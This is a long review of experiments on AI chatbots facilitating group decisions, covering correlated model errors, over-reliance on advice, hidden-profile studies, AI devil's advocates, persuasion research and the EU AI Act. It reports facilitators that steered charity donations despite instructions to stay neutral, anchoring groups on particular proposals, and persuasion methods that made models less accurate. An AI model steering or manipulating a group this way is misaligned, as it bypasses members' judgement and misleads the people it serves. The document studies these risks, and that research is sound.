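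Asking a second model is a less reliable check than it seems, because models share many of their mistakes. On a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In a small comparison of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors that the two companies' models had in common.

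The same problem can arise if each of the five committee members asked a chatbot about the reading programme the night before. Their agreement could then amount to little more than one judgement, even if they never discussed the programme with each other. A facilitator that agreed with them would add very little. It should count the chatbot answers as one source, as it would if all five members had read the same brochure.

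### How people use advice from an AI

The copying model assumed that members adopt the AI's answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Real people are a little more discerning. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did both. Their AI adviser was right 75% of the time, and they overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. Because most of the advice was correct, about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

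The study also compared different ways of presenting the advice. People followed the AI more often with some interfaces than others, but richer interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. A more detailed explanation from the facilitator may therefore not protect the committee. Reasons help only if members can judge them, and members can probably judge an objection about a missing comparison group but may not be able to judge a dispute about statistics.

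People often give AI advice partial weight instead of copying it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to their final portfolios. The researchers also found that two leading models gave substantively different recommendations when they had identical information. A committee's decision could therefore depend partly on which company's facilitator it happened to use. (How persuasive AI can be, and whether people notice, is a separate problem.)

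Advice can also make people too ready to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Merely having access to it almost stopped participants from answering "I don't know". Their answers were more often wrong, and they felt more confident in them. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI.

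This matters for the school committee because "we don't know yet" may be the best answer to whether the programme works. If the facilitator persuaded members to replace their confident yes with an equally confident no, they would still hold an unsupported conclusion. In its message, the facilitator avoids this by criticising the trial without claiming that the programme is useless. It could also offer to help the committee plan a better trial. The payment result is mildly encouraging, since committee members have a real stake in the outcome and will have to explain it to parents.

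### Why accuracy doesn't settle questions of value

These calculations assume that the question has a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a ground truth, and Estlund explicitly sets aside whether it makes sense to call a political choice correct. A good trial could show whether the programme raises reading scores, but no trial could show that the AI is right 80% of the time about whether reading matters more than music.

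Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, there is no agreed list of them to check the AI or the committee against, so the 60% and the 80% would both be guesses. The AI's record on factual questions doesn't show how accurate it is on moral ones. A model may be excellent at spotting weak trials and still have picked up its preference for music from the people who wrote or rated its training data.

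Copying the AI's answer also does a different kind of harm on the question of music. A member who adopts its answer to the factual question gives up some independence but may gain accuracy. If she adopts its view on music, she gives up her own judgement about what her school should be for, and no one can show that she has gained anything in return. The members' authority matters most on questions like this, where the AI has no demonstrated advantage.

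Most real decisions mix the two kinds of question, so the facilitator has to separate them. It can say how sure it is that the trial is weak. It can also say that 40 pupils would lose their lessons, if the budget shows this, and that nobody has consulted those pupils. It should be especially careful with its tone when the members weigh the pupils' loss against better reading, because a committee that has just watched it find a serious flaw in the trial may be ready to accept its view on the violin lessons too.

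## Does AI facilitation lead groups to better decisions?

Most arguments for intervening when a group goes wrong rely on the assumption that intervention leads to better decisions. Two large experiments published in the autumn of 2026 tested this with hidden profiles, where members have to pool what they know. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the AI facilitator got people to share more facts but did not improve their choices. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the facilitator helped many more groups agree on the right answer. Both facilitators worked only with what members said, so the experiments don't show what happens when an AI supplies its own evidence or says it disagrees.

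### More facts but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues gave groups of five people ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, some good, some bad and some irrelevant, and each member saw about half of the 30. If a good fact counts as one point and a bad one as minus one, the city of Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member saw, Myloria scored 3 and the other two cities scored 1 or 2 each. A group that voted without talking would probably have chosen the wrong city unanimously.

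The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant with no special training or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. The researchers instructed it to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a running tally of pros and cons.

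Groups with the AI facilitator brought up about three more facts than groups without help, while the single message and the human facilitator made no significant difference. In 61% of the AI's groups, all five members contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help. One reason may be that the AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated the prompting, but others felt singled out.

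Sharing more facts did not lead to better choices. Among groups with the AI facilitator, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 30% of those with a human facilitator, 21% of those that saw the message and 31% of those without help. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI did harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6, which makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this facilitator and task.

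Groups had trouble using the facts they had shared. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have picked by adding up the facts its members mentioned. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the 70 groups with an AI facilitator. In at least 28 of those groups, members had said enough to put Eldoron ahead but still chose another city, even though the AI's job included keeping score. Facts about Myloria, everyone's early favourite, were almost twice as strongly associated with the final choice as facts about Eldoron. The researchers suggest that people may have interpreted new facts in light of their first impressions.

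Adding up points is not the only sensible way to choose a city. A group that cared a lot about nightlife might have had a good reason to prefer Myloria. The experiment also had no groups that saw all 30 facts from the start, so it did not measure how often well-informed people choose Eldoron. But in earlier hidden-profile experiments, groups with full information were much more likely to choose the best option.

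Most groups agreed on the wrong city. About 207 of the 281 groups chose a city other than Eldoron, and in at least 180 of those, all five members reported the same decision afterwards. Participants in every condition thought they had done well.

### Summaries, nudges and a devil's advocate

Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings of average, good or exceptional, on criteria such as teaching and funding. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the largest number of exceptional ratings.

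| Exceptional ratings seen by | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On their own information, the three members favoured three different candidates, and one of them was right.

The facilitator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. Whenever someone posted, the model scored how helpful each action would be at that moment, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words; otherwise it stayed silent. Quick agreement without considering alternatives raised the score for playing devil's advocate, while existing disagreement or a recent devil's advocate message lowered it. If anyone posted while the model was working, the system discarded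 the model's output and started again from the latest conversation.

Some groups had one facilitator that posted to everyone. In others, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the public and private conditions. With the two facilitated conditions combined, a rough 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 7 to 41 percentage points. The researchers excluded 48 other groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote, which could bias the comparison if the facilitator affected who stayed to the end.

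The experiment tested summaries, devil's advocate messages and nudges together, so it can't show which of them helped. Nearly every participant saw a summary. In the public condition, 76% of participants saw a devil's advocate message and 59% saw a nudge, compared with 56% and 22% in the private condition. Comparing groups that received a devil's advocate message with groups that didn't wouldn't show whether those messages helped, because the system sent them to groups that were agreeing too quickly.

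The summaries may explain much of this result. They listed the exceptional ratings that members had mentioned for each candidate, and participants knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right one. Once members had shared enough, a good summary nearly showed them the answer. In the city experiment, the AI also kept a tally, but members had no rule that the option with the most good points should win.

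The hiring facilitator had another advantage that few real facilitators would have. The instructions for the public version listed which member held private ratings on which criteria, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A facilitator could do the same for the school committee only if it knew in advance that the quiet member had heard something about another school.

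### How much of the improvement was agreement?

A hiring group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by improving people's judgement, or simply by getting people who disagreed to settle on one candidate. Participants also had a financial reason to settle, because they received a bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate.

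Facilitated groups sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, after adjusting for how much they talked, and were much more likely to vote unanimously. (However, AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus when groups of three divided a donation budget among charities.) Córdova and colleagues do not report how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but only one set of counts fits their published odds ratios for unanimity.

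| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 | 65% |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Public facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 | 68% |

Unanimous groups were right about equally often with and without a facilitator. Facilitation reduced the number of split groups from 23 to 8 or 9. Most of the additional agreements were correct, but a few more groups also agreed on the wrong person, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

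Groups that agreed without facilitation were right 65% of the time. If facilitation had only made more groups unanimous, with the same accuracy, each facilitated condition would have had about 24 or 25 correct groups, compared with the 26 observed. The data therefore don't show that agreement is more trustworthy when it is facilitated.

The facilitator may still have helped. The groups that would otherwise have split may have been the harder cases, and getting them to the right answer 65% of the time would be a real success, since only a third would have been right if they had picked a candidate at random. But some of the 23 split groups may have had two votes for the best candidate, and those groups would have chosen correctly under majority rule without help. A committee that decides by majority could therefore gain less from this facilitator than the 24-point improvement suggests.

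Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough information by the end of the discussion to put candidate A ahead by their own count. Private facilitation produced 11 more correct decisions than no facilitation, and nine of those came from groups in which at most one member had seen enough. Public facilitation also produced 11 more, but four came from such groups and the other seven came from groups in which two or three members had seen enough.

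The researchers suggest that private facilitators may help a group act correctly on limited knowledge, for instance by repeating a colleague's point that a member would otherwise have dismissed. But members may also have gone along with a colleague who happened to be right, which would be much less reassuring because they could just as easily go along with one who is wrong. The numbers are small, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

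### Public or private messages

The same number of groups decided correctly with public and private facilitators, but with only 46 groups in each condition, one type could be considerably better than the other. The two seem to have changed the discussion in different ways. Groups with a public facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators did not bring up significantly more than groups without a facilitator, but they repeated commonly known ratings about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed.

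Participants preferred the public facilitator, rating it higher on all eight questions about its usefulness. Seven of the differences were statistically significant, and the largest was in whether participants felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people with private facilitators complained that members received different messages and wished everyone could see the same ones.

The complaint is reasonable, because if a private facilitator tells one committee member that the trial had no comparison group and tells another that the budget deadline is close, neither can check whether it is treating them evenly. In this experiment, private messages also showed no clear gain in accuracy over public ones, which would have been the strongest argument for them. A public facilitator is therefore the better default, though a private message may still suit someone who is afraid to speak.

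### Why the two experiments disagree

The difference between the two results is probably not due to chance, because the rough confidence intervals for the two effects do not overlap. But the experiments differed in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When a message scored above 70 out of 100 |
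| What the AI did | Drew out facts and kept a tally | Summarised, nudged and played devil's advocate |
| Members' starting information | Favoured the same wrong city | Favoured three different candidates, one of them right |
| How to recognise the best option | Members' own judgement | A simple count |
| Pay | Fixed | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Counted as correct | Most members reported choosing the best city | All three voted for the best candidate |
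| Correct without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the AI | 23% | 56.5% |

Timing probably explains part of the difference. Participants in the city experiment complained of repetitive messages and of feeling rushed, and the AI's messages averaged 79 words in a ten-minute discussion. A facilitator that stays silent until it has something useful to add would leave more time to think. But in most of the city groups, members had already shared enough to put Eldoron ahead, so the timing of the AI's reminders to share does not explain why the groups failed.

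Playing devil's advocate is a more promising explanation, because it could make people reconsider facts they had heard and ignored. The hiring facilitator named the candidate the group was leaning towards and argued for another, using what members had already said, whereas the AI in the city experiment never questioned the group's favourite.

GPT-5 is also a better model than GPT-4o, and late-2026 models are better than both. A newer model might write clearer summaries and notice when a discussion was going wrong. But it would not necessarily have led the city groups to better decisions, because the AI there largely did what the researchers had asked. If a model is instructed to collect facts and keep score, a more intelligent one may only do those tasks better.

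Group size could have affected the results. In a ten-minute meeting, each person has less time to speak in a group of five than in a group of three. A group of three can also reach unanimity more easily, which would help under the hiring experiment's strict measure.

For a group converging on a mistake, the most important difference between the two experiments may be the members' starting positions. In the hiring experiment, one member always had information that favoured the right candidate, so the facilitator had a real disagreement to work with, whereas nobody in the city experiment started with information that favoured Eldoron. The groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied in 2006 had no facilitator, but they did far better when members disagreed in this way than when everyone began by favouring the same wrong candidate.

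The starting point can't fully explain the results, because groups without a facilitator did almost equally well in the two new experiments. Based on Schulz-Hardt's figures, the hiring groups should have done far better. The stricter measure explains part of this gap, since 65% of the hiring groups that reached unanimity without a facilitator were right. The city task was also easier in one respect. When all the facts were known, Eldoron led the next city by four points, while the best candidate led by a single rating, so one missing rating could erase the candidate's lead.

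However, the encouraging result comes from an easier case, in which the members were not all biased towards the same wrong candidate. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the harder case. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that summaries, nudges and a devil's advocate can correct a group whose members all arrive with the same mistaken preference.

The school committee partly resembles each of the two experiments. The quiet member knows something that counts against the reading programme, like the member of the hiring group whose information pointed to the right candidate. The four supporters all rely on the 20% rise, much as the five people in a city group all began with facts that favoured Myloria. The committee also has no agreed rule for turning its facts into an answer. Even if a facilitator listed every known fact about the trial, the members might still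 not see why the missing comparison group matters.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using the hiring facilitator with city groups and removing one kind of message at a time. It should also include groups whose members start out favouring the right option. Neither earlier experiment had such groups, so neither shows how often a facilitator would talk a group out of a sound decision. Interference is a real possibility, since in another hidden-profile experiment, on the messaging app LINE, the groups whose AI agent never intervened made the most accurate decisions.

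### Arguing with the majority

Two of the hiring study's researchers had earlier helped test an AI devil's advocate without the summaries and nudges. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 groups of two or three people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group judged eight real cases, and a separate AI adviser gave a prediction for each one. The researchers had deliberately trained the adviser on biased data, so it did especially badly on Black defendants with few previous crimes.

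The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in the later experiments. In some groups it argued against the adviser's prediction, and in others against what most members first thought. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout, replying when someone defended the position it was challenging.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that took part throughout and argued against the adviser made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The improvement was small and barely significant (p = 0.047), so with four versions tested, it could be due to chance. Neither version that argued against the majority had a significant effect.

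The failure is discouraging because a facilitator would have to argue against the majority when a group converges on a questionable conclusion. It is not conclusive, because only 23 groups had one version of the devil's advocate and 17 had the other. The model's poor performance may also have contributed to the failure. It sometimes repeated the same argument or asked about information nobody had, and one participant suggested ignoring it.

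What the facilitator challenges could also matter, since people may find it easier to accept that a computer's prediction is wrong than that they are wrong themselves. Chiang and colleagues observed that discussions were shorter when the interactive devil's advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the adviser, and they suspect that being contradicted made people less confident and less willing to talk. If that is right, a facilitator might do better to question the report of the reading trial than to argue with the four members who believe it, though nobody has tested this directly.

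Participants in the most accurate condition thought worst of their own performance. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than participants without a devil's advocate did. In the city experiment, most groups chose wrongly but were pleased with their performance. A company that judged its facilitator by asking users whether the meeting went well could therefore remove the feature that helped them most.

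### When there is no right answer

Hidden-profile experiments can measure accuracy because the researchers build a right answer into the task. Many group decisions have no right answer, or none that anyone can check, so studies of them measure things like how many arguments people consider or how far their opinions move. These are relevant to the quality of a decision, but a group can improve on any of them and still choose badly.

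Vuk and colleagues built a bot to raise arguments that were missing from group discussions about AI in healthcare. In the smaller of their two experiments, with 1,786 people, groups used an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. The count excluded the bot's own messages but included arguments that participants took up from them. Since the bot offered up to three arguments per discussion, and groups used only one or two more with it in each experiment, people may mostly have been taking up its suggestions rather than thinking of new arguments.

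The bot also didn't make participation more equal. In the larger experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had less opportunity to contribute, although the distribution of comments did not change. Vuk and colleagues suggest that ten minutes was too short and that some of the bot's arguments interrupted the discussion. A wider range of arguments could help a group whose members have all overlooked the same objection, but it is unknown whether the group would change its mind and whether the change would be for the better.

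*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compares an AI facilitator that looks for agreement with one that looks for missing views. Sixteen master's students in the Netherlands, split into four groups, discussed two climate policies: compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group used both facilitators, one for each policy.

The consensus-seeking AI summarised common ground and suggested compromises. The other AI compared the discussion with profiles based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a type of person whose view was missing, and presented such a person's likely objections with supporting evidence. Both intervened after every two and a half minutes of discussion.

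With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also reported that the latter AI did more to bring in new arguments and, to a lesser extent, to make disagreeing with the dominant view easier. These results fit the worry that seeking common ground can strengthen what a like-minded group already believes. But four groups are far too few to establish this, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

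A group can become more moderate without making a better decision. An AI that always supplies the opposing case could weaken a group's support for a good policy. If the group favours a bad policy, moderation is an improvement but may not go far enough. Without an independent way to judge the policy, researchers can't tell from the direction of the change whether the group has moved away from a good policy or a bad one.

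Changes of opinion in other experiments are equally ambiguous. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after a balanced one. But 33% did so even after talking to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion. Other studies measure the quality of the conversation instead, such as *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which measures whether people justify their claims and respect one another's arguments.

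Córdova and colleagues leave open whether a facilitator that keeps to process helps when a task has no right answer or no decisive fact to bring out. Even then, an experiment could test what members have learned, such as whether the school committee's members know that their trial lacked a comparison group and how many pupils would lose their music lessons. If a facilitator left them better informed on both points, that would be an improvement, even if they still voted as they had planned.

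## How a facilitator can steer a group without taking a side

An AI facilitator may change what a group decides even if it doesn't help the group decide better. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this when small groups divided real money among charities. The facilitators had no side to take and barely affected how much members agreed, but one charity received noticeably less when a facilitator was present.

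### The charity experiment

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran two studies with a total of 879 participants in online groups of three. In each round, a group saw three charities from a list of nine. Members privately divided a budget among the three, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Every group played three rounds, each with a different kind of facilitation. The charities received $7,200 in all, and groups whose members' final divisions were more alike had more influence over how the money was split.

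The smaller study compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The larger one, with 675 people, used only Gemini and included rounds without a facilitator. In some rounds, Gemini acted as a summariser that restated members' views and pointed out common ground. In others, it acted as a questioner that watched for six problems, such as hasty agreement or one person dominating, and stepped in when it saw one.

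| Larger study, average per discussion | No facilitator | Summariser | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
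| "I felt heard and understood", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. They had little room to do so, because members ended with the same or nearly the same split in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially those who said they cared how the money was allocated. In their written comments, many praised the facilitators for making sure everyone was heard. But members' shares of the conversation didn't become more equal, and the summariser wrote more than all three members put together. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The rating for feeling heard didn't go up either, as it should have if people were getting a better hearing without speaking more often. The researchers also report that participants trusted the process more, although none of their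 survey questions were about trust.

### Where the money moved

The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. An even split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of that share. If a city used such a facilitator to divide $10 million among three causes, a 5.5-point shift would move $550,000.

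Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors, numbers that pull later judgements towards them. One discussion from the smaller study shows how this could happen. The group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the group wanted to give the orphans anything. The first member then said giving them nothing would be fine too. Gemini put 50/50/0 to the group and asked whether anyone would argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody did, and the group settled the matter in under three minutes.

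One member had tentatively chosen that split, and Gemini turned it into the proposal that everyone else would have to argue against. The word "symbolic" also made the alternative sound pointless. The members all preferred animals, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

GPT-5 mini was less restrained in another discussion. Before anyone had given an opinion, it offered three splits and labelled one of them "urgent need". In their first answer, one member just picked that option.

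The evidence for steering has limits. Parisi and colleagues did not plan the analysis of individual charities and describe it as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a shift, although a result as strong as the one for the women's charity (p < 0.001) would rarely occur by chance even in 18 attempts. A more serious problem is that each charity came up in only about 75 discussions of each kind, and members of a group usually gave similar final answers. Three matching answers from one group are closer to one observation than to three, so a test that counted them separately would overstate the certainty. The researchers also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal charity in the smaller study, but every round of that study had a facilitator, so the comparison groups must have come from the larger study.

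The evidence for the anchoring explanation is weaker still, because it comes from reading transcripts. A facilitator that repeats whatever unusual split somebody mentions should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, so the effects should roughly cancel out. It would have had to repeat mostly low proposals to lower the average for the women's charity. The shift was also larger with the questioner, whose job was not to summarise, though the difference (5.5 versus 3.8 points) could be chance. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that the facilitators moved some money, but the explanation of how they did so is only a plausible guess.

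The result is more troubling because, in the larger study, the researchers had told the summariser not to suggest amounts and the questioner not to "lead, persuade, or introduce ideas". If the shift is real, telling a model to be neutral isn't enough to make it neutral.

### When a human moderator has a view

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested the effect of moderators who favour one side. In a Yale politics course, 107 students cast binding votes on their own coursework, without knowing they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups and discussed each question for 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the moderators, who were graduate students, either to stay neutral or to read three short scripted statements in favour of one option.

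In groups with a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted to write one short paper and one long one instead of three short ones. A moderator who favoured the long paper raised that figure by about 20 percentage points. When voting on exams, 94% of students with a neutral moderator chose a midterm and a final that didn't cover the whole course. A moderator who favoured a single cumulative exam lowered that figure by about 20 points. Moderators who backed the popular option had smaller and less certain effects, partly because most students already supported it.

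A facilitator can reverse a small committee's likely decision by shifting each member's chance of voting yes by 20 percentage points. Suppose five members vote independently on whether to buy the reading programme, and the majority decides. If each member has a 60% chance of voting for it, the committee will buy it 68% of the time. If the facilitator lowers each member's chance to 40%, that falls to 32%.

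In the discussion about papers, the biased moderators began with "one little tip from my experience" and said only just before the vote that their option was "probably best". Students could easily have taken the earlier arguments for impartial help. The experiment can't separate the effect of the moderator's role from the effect of the arguments, which might have worked just as well coming from a student.

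Spada and Vreeland also gave some groups a strict rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone speaks twice. In the discussion about papers, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, nearly as much as a biased moderator did. It had no significant effect in the discussion about exams, so the first result may be a fluke. If it isn't, a purely procedural rule can move votes about as much as an argument can. That would be steering under the definition used here, but many people would welcome it because it gives the minority a hearing.

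Human moderators can also differ greatly from one another. Spada and Vreeland cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' answers. With many moderators, some of their biases cancel out, unlike the biases of a single model used everywhere.

### What chatbots can do one to one

Much larger experiments have measured how well AI persuades people one on one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that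 made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before three national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

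Researchers disagree about how much personal information helps an AI persuade someone. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human debaters only when it had personal details about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual made little difference.

In all three experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. The results therefore show what a facilitator could do if instructed to push one side, but they are little evidence of what an ordinary facilitator will do. The models may also be less persuasive in a group than one-on-one, because another member may know that a claim is false and object, and because members spend much of a meeting listening to each other. In the earlier experiment on predicting reoffending, an AI that argued against the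 majority had no significant effect on accuracy.

On the other hand, a facilitator has powers that a chatbot in a private conversation doesn't. It decides who speaks next and what goes into the summary, and a member it persuades may persuade the others. In a committee split three to two, the result changes if one member of the majority switches sides. The one-to-one findings probably apply best to private facilitators like those in the hiring experiment, because only one member sees what each facilitator writes.

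### Persuasion, manipulation and accident

Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgement instead of engaging it. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if members knew what the facilitator was doing and why. Open persuasion usually passes this test. If the facilitator tells the committee that a trial without a comparison group proves little, the argument is just as sound when members know the facilitator wants to change their minds.

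Suppose the publisher of the reading programme has set up the facilitator to call on the quiet member last, with a minute left, and to leave her objection out of the summary. That is manipulation, because it would fail as soon as members found out. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* similarly describe persuasion as transparent and leaving people able to weigh the information, and manipulation as mostly covert and often exploiting psychological weaknesses. Whether a technique would fail once discovered is only a rough test, since the guidelines also treat techniques as manipulative if people can't resist them even when they notice them.

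A model might also steer the group unintentionally, dropping the quiet member's objection because its summaries tend to favour whatever most people said. The committee would see the same summary as if the steering were deliberate, and the harm to its decision would be the same. The two cases differ in what the people behind the facilitator wanted and knew. If a developer discovers this tendency and keeps it because customers like quick agreement, the steering is no longer unintended.

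### Who could exploit a facilitator

The organiser of a meeting usually writes the facilitator's instructions, and members may never see them. A school district that has already negotiated a price for a programme might write, "Keep the discussion focused on how to introduce the programme." That instruction rules out the question of whether to buy it, even though it looks like ordinary agenda-setting. Organisers have misused human moderators far more crudely. One of the two researchers behind the Yale experiment attended public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

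The obvious safeguard is to publish the facilitator's instructions before the meeting. A member could then ask why the agenda leaves out the main question. Publication helps less when the instructions look fair, and Parisi and colleagues' instructions would have reassured almost anyone. Members also need some guarantee that the model received the published text, which only the company running it can give. Spada and Vreeland suggest warning participants that a moderator may influence them, because people resist persuasion better when they expect it. But a warned committee may also dismiss a facilitator that is right about the trial.

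A participant can exploit the way a facilitator combines opinions. In one of the charity discussions, GPT-5 mini kept averaging members' proposals. At one point it listed the three members' proposed shares for aid to Sudan as 45%, 40% and 70%, and suggested 52%. If the third member had exaggerated by asking for 100%, the suggestion would have risen to 62%. A facilitator that used the middle value would have suggested 45% in both cases. But two members acting together could still move the middle value, and most arguments can't be reduced to numbers. A member can also repeat a point in different words so that it looks like a theme of the discussion.

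Members can protect themselves from a misleading summary by correcting it before they vote. This works well against misquotation but poorly against slanted emphasis, because each sentence may be accurate and the people it favours have no reason to complain. Quiet members are the most likely to need a correction but the least likely to ask for one in front of the others. They should be able to send corrections privately, and the facilitator should add these to the summary without asking the majority to approve them.

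The developer has the widest reach, because its choices affect every group that uses the model. It could favour its own products or a business partner's, but a more likely problem is that it trains the model on what users like. In the smaller charity study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Those two models wrote more than twice as many words per discussion as Claude, and participants wrote fewer messages when those models were present. Participants may have liked them for other reasons, but a developer that trained on such preferences could end up with a facilitator that talks more and leaves participants less room to contribute.

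Outsiders can check a developer only if someone keeps logs of the whole discussion, every private message and the version of the model in use. With the full discussion, an auditor can see what a summary left out. But logs also expose what people said in confidence, and members who know that strangers may read their words might hold back their doubts. A single log also can't reveal a shift of 5.5 points. An independent auditor would need many comparable groups, some without the facilitator, and would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model. (Tests for steering before release can do part of this job.)

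Organisers could also randomly assign models from different companies to the groups, as Spada and Vreeland recommend doing with human moderators. This would stop one model's quirks from affecting every group, but it would not remove biases that the models share.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in explicitly protecting "a group of persons" from manipulation. The European Commission says a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions.

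1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

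The ban can apply even if no human intends the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban might even cover a summary in which every sentence is true, because the Commission looks to EU consumer law for guidance, and under that law accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. When a system affects a group, regulators should ask how it would affect an average member.

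But the ban doesn't cover most of what could go wrong in a meeting. It excludes open persuasion and minor influence. It also excludes incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The charity facilitators would almost certainly be legal, because nobody designed them to favour a cause and a somewhat smaller donation is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission understands significant harm as a serious effect on people's health or their financial and economic interests.

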